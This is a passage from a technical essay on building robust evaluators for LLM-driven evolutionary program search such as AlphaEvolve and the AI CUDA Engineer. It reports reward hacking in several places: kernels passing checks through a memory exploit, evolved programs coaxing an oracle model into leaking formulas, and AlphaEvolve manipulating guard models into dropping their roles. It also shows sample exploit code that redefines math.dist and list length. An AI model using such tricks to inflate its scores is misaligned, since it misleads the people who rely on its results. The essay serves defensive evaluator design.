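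More generally, a score can be designed so that its error only ever counts against the candidate. When higher scores are better, the error e(x) is then never positive, so even a long search cannot find a candidate that is worse than its score. If the evaluator never underrates a candidate by more than δ, the winner is at most δ worse than the best candidate in the search, compared with 2δ when errors of up to δ can go in either direction. Counting only safe cells for the moving sofa gives a one-sided score of this kind. One-sided scores can still cause false rejections, because a good candidate can lose to a worse one that the evaluator underrates less.

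### Degenerate solutions

Some formulas reach their best value when the object collapses into something useless. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To look for a counterexample, Georgiev and colleagues scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and found the four most nearly equal distances from each vertex to other vertices. The error for a vertex is the largest ratio between any of those four distances and their mean, always dividing the larger number by the smaller, so four equal distances give an error of exactly 1.

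An octagon can make this error arbitrarily close to 1 without being close to a counterexample. In one such octagon, four vertices are close together at one end and four at the other, so each vertex is almost equally far from the four at the other end. Each group lies at heights −3h, −h, h and 3h on an arc of radius 1 centered on the middle of the other group. The distance between a vertex at height y and an opposite one at height z is then about 1 − yz, and the largest error is about 1 + 9h². The error is 1.0009 for h = 0.01 and 1.000009 for h = 0.001, but the octagon shrinks to two points as h approaches zero.

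The group prevented this by dividing the error by the square of the shortest side. The octagon's shortest side is about 2h, so dividing its excess error of 9h² by the side alone gives 9h/2, which still falls to zero as the octagon collapses. Dividing by the square gives 9/4 for every small h, so collapsing the octagon no longer reduces the normalized error.

The formula as printed divides the whole error, including the 1, by the square of the shortest side, which penalizes short sides even more. It can also rank a real solution below a near miss. Lower scores are better, but a true counterexample with a shortest side of 0.1 would score 1/0.01 = 100, while a near miss with an error of 1.2 and a shortest side of 0.2 would score 1.2/0.04 = 30. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, as mathematicians had before, but none with four. Because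 the score penalizes short sides, this is weak evidence that no such polygon exists.

Other searches settle on answers that are valid but trivial. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about graphs, and a uniform graph satisfies it with equality. The group searched for a violation and found none. They had added a penalty for graphs close to uniform, which steers the search away from the trivial answer but would also penalize a nearly uniform counterexample.

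Bérczi wanted a function that falls as a repeated geometric operation simplifies a singularity, which could help prove that the process always ends. The first few runs produced a trivial solution that looked like success, because candidates used information that changes with time, such as the number of exceptional divisors (components that the operation adds) created so far. A function that just counts down from 30 falls at every step of a 30-step test, even if the process would go on forever. Bérczi then restricted the function's input to a fixed list of properties of the current singularity.

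### How large a penalty has to be

Many evaluators let an invalid candidate keep a score but subtract a penalty:

S = score − w × violation

Cheating is unprofitable if w is larger than the gain in score per unit of violation, for every violation the search can reach. Take the two-by-two grid of four circles again, which has a score of 1. If every radius grows by x, the score rises by 4x. Each circle crosses two sides of the square by x, and four pairs of circles overlap by 2x, so the total violation is 8x + 8x = 16x. The result is

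S = 1 + 4x − 16wx

so w must be at least 1/4 to make this cheat unprofitable. If the evaluator counts only the largest violation, which is 2x, w must be at least 2. For 26 circles, where a tolerance of τ was worth 13τ, w must be at least 13. A weight that is safe for one size can therefore fail for another.

A penalty on overlapping area can fail at any weight. Georgiev and colleagues packed n copies of a shape into the smallest possible larger copy. They minimised the scale of the container plus the total area of overlap, and wrote that they had chosen the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain overlaps. The printed formula does achieve this for four unit squares, which need a container of side 2. In a container of side 2 − x, the total overlap is at least 4 − (2 − x)² = 4x − x², so the sum is at least 2 + 3x − x², which is more than 2 for any x between 0 and 1.

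Two unit squares also need a container of side 2, but they can cheat. If they sit in opposite corners of a container of side 2 − x, they overlap only in a small square of area x². For x = 1/2, the container has side 1.5 and the overlap is 0.25, for a total of 1.75. This beats every valid packing. With a weight w on the overlap, the total is

2 − x + wx²

which is smallest at x = 1/(2w), where it equals 2 − 1/(4w). This is below 2 for every finite w. A heavier weight makes the overlap smaller but never removes it, because the gain is proportional to x and the penalty only to x². If the evaluator used the square root of the area instead, the penalty would be wx, and any w above 1 would stop this cheat.

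Violations that come in whole numbers are easier to handle. In another of the group's problems, the aim is to choose as many numbers up to N as possible such that, for any chosen a and b, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The score is the share of the N numbers chosen, minus the number of pairs that break this rule. The share is at most 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below, and any positive score proves that the set is valid. The paper's description of the score mistakenly subtracts the number of pairs that obey the rule. Code written that way would have rejected the best known construction, which AlphaEvolve found easily, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

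A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how close a penalty can come to failing. The task is to lay rectangular tiles on an n × n grid, using as few as possible, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 tiles for n = 2,025. The group's score was the number of tiles plus a penalty of 1 for each uncovered square too many or too few in any row or column. One tile covering the entire grid leaves all 2n rows and columns one square short. With weight w, its score is

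1 + 2nw

For n = 2,025 and w = 1, the single useless tile scores 4,051, much worse than the true optimum's 2,112. With w = 1/2 it would score 2,026 and beat the optimum, as it would for any w below about 0.52.

For overlapping tiles, the group used an infinite penalty. This needs no calibration and ensures that an overlap never improves the score, but it gives the search no direction, since a tiling with one small overlap scores the same as one with hundreds. They also used an infinite penalty when fitting squares into a unit square. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for seven sizes between 10 and 50 squares but missed them for some larger sizes. The penalty may not be the cause, because in search mode an evolved program can use its own graded penalty while it looks for a solution, as long as it returns a valid one.

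A rule can also be too strict for the goal. Bérczi's first evaluator required the ranking function to fall at every step. Natural measures of these singularities often stay level for several steps before they improve, so the rule discarded candidates that allowed a pause, and the search barely advanced. The later version required a new best value at least once every five steps. So that clear progress still counted, it also penalized a function heavily for failing to fall when the main measure fell, and more lightly for failing to fall when a secondary measure fell.

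### Google's advice on constraints

Google Cloud gives AlphaEvolve customers two kinds of advice that are hard to combine. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness out of the reward and giving a wrong candidate a failing score however fast or cheap it is, which it calls the primary defense against gaming. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit for passing some of the tests and treating even hard constraints as soft penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to being valid, because a pass-or-fail result gives the search less information.

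Google Cloud warns in its guide to reward hacking that AlphaEvolve may score higher by ignoring a soft constraint. It advises customers to raise the constraint's weight substantially and, if that fails, to write in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. Raising the weight would work for the four circles but not for the two squares. The written instruction may lead the model to propose fewer invalid candidates, but any it still proposes will keep their high scores and can become parents.

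Ranking every valid candidate above every invalid one avoids most of this conflict. If valid scores are never negative, the evaluator can do this without a weight to choose, by giving a valid candidate its ordinary score and an invalid one minus the size of its violation. Among invalid candidates, smaller violations still score higher. The drawback is that the score drops sharply when a candidate becomes even slightly invalid. An excellent packing with a tiny overlap ranks below a terrible valid one, so the search may abandon it even when a small repair would make it a record.

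### Adding several goals together

Weighted sums have a similar problem when one part is easy to improve. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may concentrate on one sub-score and ignore the rest. Suppose the score is accuracy minus running time in milliseconds. A program that is 95 percent accurate and takes 120 milliseconds scores 0.95 − 120 = −119.05. A program that returns a wrong answer after 1 millisecond scores −1, so it ranks higher.

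Google Cloud advises rescaling the parts of a score to comparable ranges before adding them. Dividing the times by 200 changes the scores to 0.35 for the accurate program and −0.005 for the fast one, which ranks them correctly. But doubling the weight on time gives −0.25 and −0.01, so the fast but useless program ranks first again. Google recommends reducing the weight of the dominant part, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate.

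A weighted sum of scores can't express some preferences, whatever the weights. Suppose that one program scores 1 and 0 on two goals, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. With positive weights u and v, the third gets 0.45(u + v), but the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5(u + v), so the sum never ranks the balanced program first, even if the user prefers it. This happens because, when the scores are plotted, the balanced program lies below the straight line between the other two.

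Google Cloud suggests requiring a minimum score on one goal and maximising the other. Here, requiring at least 0.4 on the first goal and maximising the second would select the balanced program. If the evaluator instead returns the metrics separately, AlphaEvolve keeps the best program on each metric, as well as the programs that no other program beats overall. Google Cloud recommends at most five metrics, because with more, almost every program is best at something. The evaluator still needs a hard test of correctness when metrics are separate. Without one, the database would keep the program that returns a wrong answer in 1 millisecond, because it is the fastest.

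Google also prefers sums to ratios, which are numerically unstable. A ratio with running time in the denominator can grow without limit as the time approaches zero. The polygon score is also a ratio, but a degenerate polygon's small denominator makes its score worse. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes returning the sub-scores and penalties along with the combined score, which makes it easier to see which part caused a sudden gain.

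### When the surprising result is right

An unexpected score can come from a sound evaluator, because the people who set up the search may be wrong about what is possible. If they adjust the evaluator until it gives the score they expected, they won't find out that they were wrong.

This happened to Georgiev and colleagues with a problem named after de Bruin and Sharma. Take a polynomial of degree n whose roots z₁, …, zₙ add up to zero, and let w₁, …, wₙ₋₁ be its critical points. The problem asks which pairs of non-negative numbers α and β make

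Σ|wₖ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|zⱼ|⁴ + β(Σ|zⱼ|²)²

true for every such polynomial. Each polynomial rules out the pairs for which the inequality fails. AlphaEvolve looked for polynomials that left as small an area of possible pairs as it could.

The group thought they knew the final region, and expected every α below 0.6 to fail for n = 5 and β = 0. AlphaEvolve could rule out only values below about 0.543, so its score was worse than expected. One polynomial of the type it found is (z − 2)³(z + 3)². Its critical points are 2, 2, −3 and −1, whose fourth powers add up to 114, while the fourth powers of its roots add up to 210. The inequality therefore requires α to be at least 114/210, or about 0.543.

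The group discovered its own oversight through the polynomials. It had derived the value 0.6 from a standard inequality that is exact only if all the roots have the same absolute value. In the important case of real roots, every root must then be r or −r for some number r, and five such roots can't add up to zero unless r is zero. The value 0.6 was large enough, but not the smallest possible. A similar oversight affected the other end of the region, where the smallest β for n = 5 and α = 0 was 0.21 instead of 0.28.

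The surprise was informative because the score could err in only one direction. Apart from rounding, a polynomial can rule out only pairs that really fail, so the remaining region could be too large but not too small. If the evaluator had erred in the other direction, the search might have shrunk the region to the size the group expected, and they would have taken an exploit as confirmation of their mistaken expectation.

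The remaining region was only evidence, because a better search might have found a polynomial that ruled out more of it. The group therefore stated the new values as conjectures. Tang's *An Interpolation Approach to Schoenberg Type Inequalities* (2025) developed a method that proves bounds for two exponents and uses them to derive bounds for the exponents in between. Georgiev and colleagues report that Tang has since used this method to prove both conjectured inequalities, and *Kushel–Tyaglov's problem, sharp Schoenberg-type inequalities and majorization relations* (2026) describes the de Bruin–Sharma problem as resolved.

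It was natural to suspect the evaluator in the triangle search because the result contradicted a theorem. The de Bruin–Sharma result went against only a belief, and its degree-five polynomial was simple enough to check by hand.

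## Evaluators that the candidate program can influence

A candidate program and its evaluator are *separate* if the program can affect its score only through the output it is meant to return. In the circle-packing problem, that output is 26 centers and 26 radii. If a deterministic evaluator gives the saved numbers a different score when the program is no longer running, the program was influencing the evaluator in some other way.

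A candidate may still be able to influence an evaluator whose source code is fixed, because the two often run on the same machine. Google Cloud customers choose where the evaluator runs, and Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* scores circle packings on the user's own computer in a "local exec() sandbox". Python's exec runs program text inside the process that calls it, so the candidate and evaluator share memory, libraries and a random number generator unless the evaluator first starts a separate process.

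Two lines in a candidate are then enough to ruin the score:

```
import math
math.dist = lambda p, q: 10
```

A candidate program that runs in the same process as the evaluator can replace Python's `math.dist` with a function that always returns 10. If the evaluator uses `math.dist` to check for overlaps, every pair of circles will appear to be 10 apart. The candidate can then return 26 circles of radius 0.5, all centered in the middle of the square, and score a sum of radii of 13, about five times the best valid sum. An evaluator in a separate process would still have the original function and reject this packing.

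Candidates can influence a score through at least five channels:

| Channel | How a candidate could use it |
|---|---|
| Return types | Return an object that misreports its own length |
| Shared memory or state | Pick up a stored correct answer, or replace a function that the evaluator calls |
| The clock | Return before the work is finished, or do the work before the timer starts |
| Randomness | Reset a shared random number generator, which makes the test points predictable |
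| Language models used in scoring | Send text that changes how the model answers |

As an example of the randomness channel, suppose an evaluator estimates the area of a shape from random points, which it draws after the candidate has run. If the candidate shares a random number generator with the evaluator and resets it just before returning, it gets the same points every time, even if the user meant them to change. Giving the evaluator its own generator, in its own process, prevents this.

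### The redefined list

One mathematician in the *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* study, where exploits were common, found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". A cap set evaluator shows how this could work. In Python, len(x) runs a length function that belongs to the type of x, and a program can define new types:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
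        return 1000
```

Suppose a candidate puts four vectors in a Points list whose length method returns 1,000. An evaluator that loops through the list uses Python's own iteration code, so it finds the four vectors and confirms that no three of them sum to zero. If it then returns len(points) as the score, it calls the candidate's length method and reports a cap set of size 1,000. A candidate could also define a number type for which every less-than comparison is false, which would pass a careless packing check in the same way NaN values do.

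Copying the output into plain data before scoring removes this class of exploit. The candidate's process can write its answer as JSON, a text format that holds numbers, words and lists but no program code. The evaluator reads the text in another process and builds ordinary lists from it, so the length of each list is the number of items it contains. The candidate can still write 1,000 invented vectors, but the evaluator will check all 1,000.

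The copy of the candidate's output has to include every level, because converting only the outer list leaves any unusual objects inside it unchanged. Python's pickle format is unsuitable because loading a pickle file can run code. Plain data still needs to be checked, since Python's JSON reader accepts NaN. *RadonBench* (Xu et al.) checks that each returned set of points has the right shape and consists of distinct points with finite whole-number coordinates, then recomputes the score.

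### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI corrected its results for the AI CUDA Engineer because the evaluator was not fully separated from the programs it tested. The system uses language models and evolutionary search to turn operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, into CUDA kernels, small programs that should produce the same results faster on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its running time. The prompts for new kernels included up to five earlier ones that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel with a false speedup could become an example for later kernels.

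*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported Sakana AI's original claim that its system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch for common operations. Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. After the release, Twitter user main_horse tested the kernels and helped the company identify further cheating.

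By 24 February, Sakana AI had apologised and explained that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said in its statement that this happened in "a number of cases" and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The corrected report describes the affected kernels as "a small percentage of cases".

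Sakana AI did not describe the memory exploit in detail. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its own benchmark, includes an exploit that fits the description. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from a region of memory that already holds the correct answer. The kernel therefore passes the comparison, and it gets an excellent time because it has done no work. An evaluator can prevent this by filling the output memory with NaN values before each run, or by running the kernel before PyTorch has produced an answer.

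GPU timing is another weak point. The CPU launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish, so an evaluator that stops its timer too early measures only the time taken to launch it. A candidate could also store its answer from the first timed run and return it in later runs on the same input. The evaluator should wait for the GPU to finish all its work before stopping the timer, and change the input before each run.

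The corrected report still gives a median speedup of 1.52 for the 186 tasks where the kernel at least matched PyTorch, and speedups of 50 or more for some operations. A small share of false results barely affects a median, but it can account for most of the largest speedups. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that a newer system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 of the tasks, but only 1.49 after excluding tasks that allowed exploits. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120.

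METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks. If the follow-up excluded 40 of its 200 tasks, those 40 must have averaged a speedup of about 9.7 to raise the overall average that much.

The newer system used different language models, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 does not directly correct the February figures. The fall also combines the effects of several kinds of exploit. Some tasks had outputs so small that precision errors could dominate them. With a tolerance of 10^−5, a kernel that returns only zeros passes any task whose correct outputs are all smaller than that, without interfering with the evaluator. The follow-up's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels from several initial states and measures running time in more than one way.

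### Language models inside the evaluator

When scoring uses a language model, the candidate program can change the model's behaviour through the text it sends, a channel that ordinary code doesn't have. Georgiev and colleagues ran two experiments in which the evolved programs could call language models.

In the first experiment, each program had to identify hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at any point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. It could also spend 10 units to consult a second model, which did not know the function but could write code. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

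The early programs played as intended. They asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then gave the answers and ten values of the function to the second model, which wrote code to search for the exact formula. The group tested every program on about a hundred functions to avoid rewarding programs that worked on only a few. This took hundreds of model calls per candidate, so the group could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

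The oracle was instructed never to reveal the function completely, but the programs eventually found questions that sometimes made it repeat the formula in its reply, for example "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". From then on, the best programs only got better at extracting the formula quickly. The evaluator still judged the guesses correctly, but the programs were getting the answers from the oracle instead of working them out.

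The group then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". A free reply can reveal a whole formula, but picking out one function from a million can take 20 yes-or-no questions. The restriction stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, especially when the functions were complicated. If nine answers in ten are correct, a program that needs ten correct answers will get them only 35 percent of the time. The evolved programs did better than programs without access to language models, but were less reliable than the group had hoped.

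The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player can ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards. Each program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Choosing a door at random earns $70 on average.

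A player can always win $110 by asking a guard, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" A truthful guard gives the right answer. A liar does too, because it has to lie about the lie it would have told. The third guard behaves like one or the other, depending on the door. If the answer is no, the same kind of question about Door B identifies the right door. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy of this kind, but it earned only $83, because the models playing the guards could not reliably answer such convoluted questions.

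The $83 gives a rough estimate of how often they were right. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The player finds the $110 with probability p if it is behind Door A, which takes one correct answer, and p² if it is behind Door B or Door C, which takes two. A wrong door is worth $50 on average. The expected winnings are therefore

50 + 60(p + 2p²)/3

which equals 83 when p is about 0.69. On this estimate, the guards answered almost a third of the questions wrongly.

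At first, clearer wording raised the average to $94. In its notes, the model identified the guards' mistakes as the bottleneck. It then proposed attacking the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules. Later programs manipulated the language models playing the guards into abandoning their roles, and winnings rose in several steps to $110.

The evaluator had scored a correct strategy $27 too low and then given a perfect score to a program that relied on manipulation. That program would not reliably win against guards who followed the rules. For example, only one of the three guards would truthfully answer a direct question about Door B. The guards' unreliability also encouraged the manipulation, because programs that asked honest questions scored lower than they deserved.

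A better model would probably make fewer mistakes as a guard, so candidate programs would gain less by manipulating it. But they could still send it text, so the evaluator would still not be separate from the programs it scores. Ordinary code could compute the guards' answers exactly if the programs asked their questions in a formal notation instead of English.

Language models are less risky as a filter before an independent test. In Sakana AI's follow-up, three model-based verifiers check each batch of eight kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and the four best-rated kernels go on to GPU tests. The verifiers were right 73 to 82 percent of the time on small sets of kernels. On tasks without gradient calculations, they raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. A faulty kernel that passes all three verifiers must still pass the GPU tests, so the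 verifiers' mistakes can waste computing time or discard a good kernel but cannot cause a false acceptance on their own.

### Google's code-level safeguards

Google Cloud recommends five general safeguards against exploits. Each catches some exploits, but all five together would not reliably stop the two lines of code that replace math.dist.

A syntax tree is the structured form of a program that a compiler builds from its text. The evaluator searches the candidate's tree for seven names (sys, os, inspect, eval, exec, getattr and setattr) and rejects the candidate if it finds any. These names give access to the operating system, the evaluator's variables and commands that run text as code. Google Cloud's API reference recommends making this check before compilation. The check doesn't catch the Points list or the change to math.dist, because neither uses a forbidden name. It also allows open,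 Python's ordinary command for reading files. A list of permitted commands would be stricter, but it would reject more harmless programs.

To confirm that fixed code is unchanged, the evaluator compares everything outside the marked block with the original. This catches an edit that removes a validity check or changes a time limit. It misses changes that happen only when the program runs, such as the new distance function. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so if the marked block comes after a fixed function, the candidate can replace that function without changing the fixed text.

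An evaluator can run the function twice on the same input and require identical outputs. This catches many programs that guess at random and occasionally succeed. It misses deterministic exploits, as well as random programs that always use the same successful seed. If both runs share a process, a candidate can also pass by saving its first answer and returning it again.

This check can reject good programs in search mode. A search that stops after 100 seconds may complete more steps in one run than in another, and so return a different packing. The difference does no harm, because both packings may be valid and the evaluator can check each one directly.

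**Flagging implausibly fast runs.** Google Cloud warns that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. A minimum-time check can also catch kernels that do nothing, but it misses a program that waits before returning a stored answer. When speed is the goal, the threshold needs to be based on hardware limits. For example, a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second needs at least a third of a millisecond to read a gigabyte, so a kernel that appears to process a gigabyte of new data in 10 microseconds cannot have read it all. When the goal is to find a finite mathematical object, a hard-coded answer is harmless if the object passes an exact check.

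**Hiding the scoring file.** Google Cloud advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. The model then can't read the tolerance, the random seed or the test cases. By default, AlphaEvolve's prompt includes only the block that the model may change, but for complex problems Google Cloud highly recommends including the surrounding code, which would expose any scoring code in the same file. Error messages can also reveal parts of the scoring code, because Python often prints the line that failed and users can send these messages back to the model.

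Even if the file is hidden from the model, the candidate program may be able to open it if both are on the same machine. The search can also find a flaw from the scores alone. In the triangle-density problem, Georgiev and colleagues didn't tell the model what its numbers meant, yet AlphaEvolve exploited the straight lines between points.

Google Cloud also suggests running the evaluator on deliberately broken functions before the search begins, to confirm that it handles compiler errors and infinite loops. Users could also test it on a list with a false length and a program that replaces math.dist. Both exploits would fail if each candidate ran in a separate process that had no access to the evaluator's files and passed back only plain data.

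### Hiding the scorer in search mode

The scorer is hard to hide in search mode because each program has to score the objects it tries. The user can give the program the evaluator's scoring function or let the model write one from the problem description.

If the model writes its own scoring function, the program doesn't directly optimise against errors in the hidden scorer. For instance, a program with a strict overlap test would not exploit a hidden tolerance of 10^−6. But a later program that happened to allow tiny overlaps would score slightly higher, and the search would favour it. The model may also misunderstand the description and write the wrong scoring function, in which case its programs will optimise the wrong quantity.

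Xu and colleagues let each program call the verifier at most 1,000 times per evaluation and return at most 32 sets of points, which the fixed evaluator then checked again. The call limit reduces how much one program can learn about the verifier's errors, but a run with 10,000 programs could still make ten million calls. The second check prevents a program from inventing its own score, but it does not correct errors in the verifier, because both checks use the same method.

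An exact scorer can be public, since knowing how the code tests a cap set doesn't help a candidate program pass with an invalid one. Secrecy is more useful when the scorer is approximate. In that case, programs can call a fast, imperfect scorer for guidance, while the strict check runs in a separate process they can't access.

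## Testing candidates in stages of rising cost

The strictest tests can take hours, and most candidates are too poor to deserve them. An evaluation cascade reserves them for candidates that have already passed cheaper ones. A cascade with three stages works like this:

```
cascade(candidate):
    for stage in 1, 2, 3:
        score = run test[stage] on candidate, for at most time_limit[stage]
        if it crashed, ran out of time or returned invalid output:
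            return FAILED, stage
        if score < threshold[stage]:
            return score, stage
    return score, FINISHED
```

For circle packing, the first test might give a program one second to pack 5 circles, the second might give it a minute to pack 26, and the third might give it an hour to pack 26 from many starting layouts. Higher thresholds for passing each test save more computing time but reject more good candidates.

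FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al.) has the simplest filter of this kind. It discards any program that exceeds the time or memory limit or returns invalid output, so a failed program can never become a parent.

In AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues let the user supply several sets of test cases of increasing difficulty. The system first runs each candidate on a small scale to remove faulty programs, and continues to harder cases only if the results so far are "sufficiently promising". They used such a cascade in the search for matrix multiplication algorithms. The evaluator ran each evolved program with several random seeds on a set of matrix sizes. It scored the program by the fewest multiplications it reached for each size and by the share of seeds that reached that number. The share of seeds lets the search rank programs even when none sets a new record, because a program that reaches a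 given number on six of 20 seeds scores higher than one that reaches it on two.

The white paper also describes an optional test in which a language model grades qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. The system can add this grade to the other scores or discard candidates with a poor grade. If the grade only discards candidates, a mistake can't cause a false acceptance, because the survivors still have to pass the other tests. If it counts toward the score, it can lift a worse program above a better one, depending on its weight. A comment in OpenEvolve's evaluator code gives accuracy 70 percent of the score and model-judged quality 30 percent. OpenEvolve's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for developers, lists a default weight of 10 percent for the model's feedback, which is off unless the user enables it. A program with accuracy 0.80 and quality 0.9 beats one with accuracy 0.85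 and quality 0.7 by 0.83 to 0.805 under the 30 percent weight, but loses by 0.81 to 0.835 under the 10 percent weight.

### What a cascade saves

Consider a search with 10,000 candidates, in which 30 percent pass the first stage and 10 percent of those pass the second:

| Stage | Candidates tested | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1 minute | 50 hours |
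| 3 | 300 | 1 hour | 300 hours |

The total is about 353 hours. Giving every candidate the last test would take 10,000 hours, 28 times as long.

The middle stage accounts for most of the time saved. Without it, 3,000 candidates would take the one-hour test, and the total would be about 3,003 hours. Dropping the first stage instead would raise the total only to about 467 hours, provided that the one-minute test rejects everything the one-second test would have rejected. The last stage still uses 85 percent of the time, so a user who wants to save more could try to send fewer candidates to it.

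The cheapest test does not always belong first. If two tests reject candidates independently, with costs a and b and pass rates p and q, running the first one first costs a + pb per candidate, and the other order costs b + qa. The first order is cheaper when

a/(1 − p) < b/(1 − q)

A one-second test that rejects 1 percent of candidates has a ratio of running time to rejection rate of 100 seconds. A one-minute test that rejects 90 percent has a ratio of 67 seconds, so it should go first, though this saves less than half a second per candidate. Checks for unsafe code should come before all other tests, whatever their ratio, because they protect the machine that runs those tests.

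### Time limits

These totals assume that every program stops, but a program with an infinite loop never does. No general method can identify all such programs in advance, so each stage needs a time limit. *Evaluate Module*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit LLM4AD, describes running each program in an isolated process with a time limit for this reason.

The time limit determines how long the evaluator spends on failures. OpenEvolve's default is 300 seconds. If a tenth of the 10,000 candidates contained an infinite loop, the evaluator would spend 83 hours waiting for them, thirty times as long as the whole first stage in the table takes. An example configuration for OpenEvolve gives each stage its own limit, with 30 seconds for quick validation and 120 for the full evaluation. With a 30-second limit, the same loops would take up about 8 hours.

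A time limit also rejects good programs that are slow. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, which searches the scientific literature for ideas before it writes each candidate. DeepEvolve allowed programs 30 minutes on one GPU. Its final algorithms beat the starting ones on all nine test problems, but eight of them ran for more than five minutes, and OpenEvolve's default limit would have rejected those eight on the same hardware. The program for predicting the course of Parkinson's disease improved its score by 12 percent, but its running time rose from about one minute to 22.

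Running tests in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computing time. Google Cloud's commercial version of AlphaEvolve accepts up to 100,000 programs per experiment and works on at most 30 in parallel. With 30 tests running at once, the cascade in the table would take about 12 hours, compared with two weeks for running the last test on every candidate.

This kind of parallelism doesn't speed up a single line of descent, because a child can't exist before the evaluator has scored its parent. The program that found AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithms came from 15 mutations. If each one needed a test of 100 compute-hours on a single machine, 15 tests in a row would take almost nine weeks. Novikov and colleagues therefore recommend splitting each test across many machines as well. With 100 machines per test, the same 15 steps would take 15 hours.

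### Google's three gates

Google Cloud tells its AlphaEvolve customers to build the evaluator as three gates, which it calls validation, verification and evaluation.

Validation checks the candidate's text without running its main code. It looks for syntax errors and security violations, such as the forbidden names in Google's code-level safeguards. If a candidate fails, the evaluator skips the other gates and returns a fixed penalty, such as −10^12, with zeros for all performance scores.

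Verification runs ordinary software tests on the candidate in an isolated environment. The evaluator reports how many tests the candidate passed, and failures count toward an overall penalty. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, because AlphaEvolve ignores a program that receives no score. Only safe and correct programs reach the third gate, evaluation, which measures speed, memory use or whatever else the user wants to improve.

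A flat penalty works only if it is lower than any score a valid program can get. *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests −10,000 or −100,000, but −10,000 can be too mild. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) scored each candidate by its negative running time. One of the operations they set out to speed up took 10 milliseconds. In microseconds, that is a score of −10,000, so with a penalty of −10,000, a program that doesn't compile would tie with the working original.

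The zeros can also cause trouble when the score is a negative running time, because zero is better than any working program can achieve. The flat penalty keeps the failed program's overall score low, but AlphaEvolve also tracks the best program on each metric, according to Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*. A failed program with a running time of zero would lead on that metric unless the system had already excluded it. Assumpção and colleagues avoid this in CodeEvolve by requiring fitness to be nonnegative, so the zero they give to failures is the lowest possible score.

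Google's pages also differ on what happens to the error logs. In its description of the three gates, the logs go into later prompts so that the model can learn from its mistakes. *Evaluator implementation patterns* describes the logs as useful for later analysis but not as a search signal. Both can be true if the logs affect what the model reads but not which programs become parents.

A program based on a good idea can fail validation because of a typing error, just as a hopeless program would. Liu and colleagues use a debugging agent that reads the error message and tries to repair the code. The candidate scores zero only if it still fails after a set number of attempts, for example five. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, five attempts would repair about 83 percent of these candidates.

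Code that runs can still return wrong answers, which may explain a suspicious result from DeepEvolve. Liu and colleagues report that its circle-packing program produced valid packings with an average sum of radii of 2.9806 over sizes from 26 to 32 circles. A packing always has room for one more tiny circle, so the best possible sum rises with the number of circles, and the average can't exceed the best sum for 32. AlphaEvolve reached 2.937 for 32 circles, and later systems have improved on that only slightly. Liu and colleagues may have calculated the average in some other way. Otherwise, either the program beat well-studied records by a wide margin or, as seems more likely, the evaluator accepted invalid packings.

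### Comparing scores from different stages

OpenEvolve's cascade runs a quick validation, then a basic performance test, then a comprehensive evaluation. It is on by default, and the user can set a threshold for each stage. OpenEvolve ranks programs by `combined_score` if the evaluator returns one. Otherwise it averages all the metrics except those used only to keep the population diverse. A candidate that stops after the first stage has no metrics from later stages, so under this rule its rank depends entirely on the easiest test.

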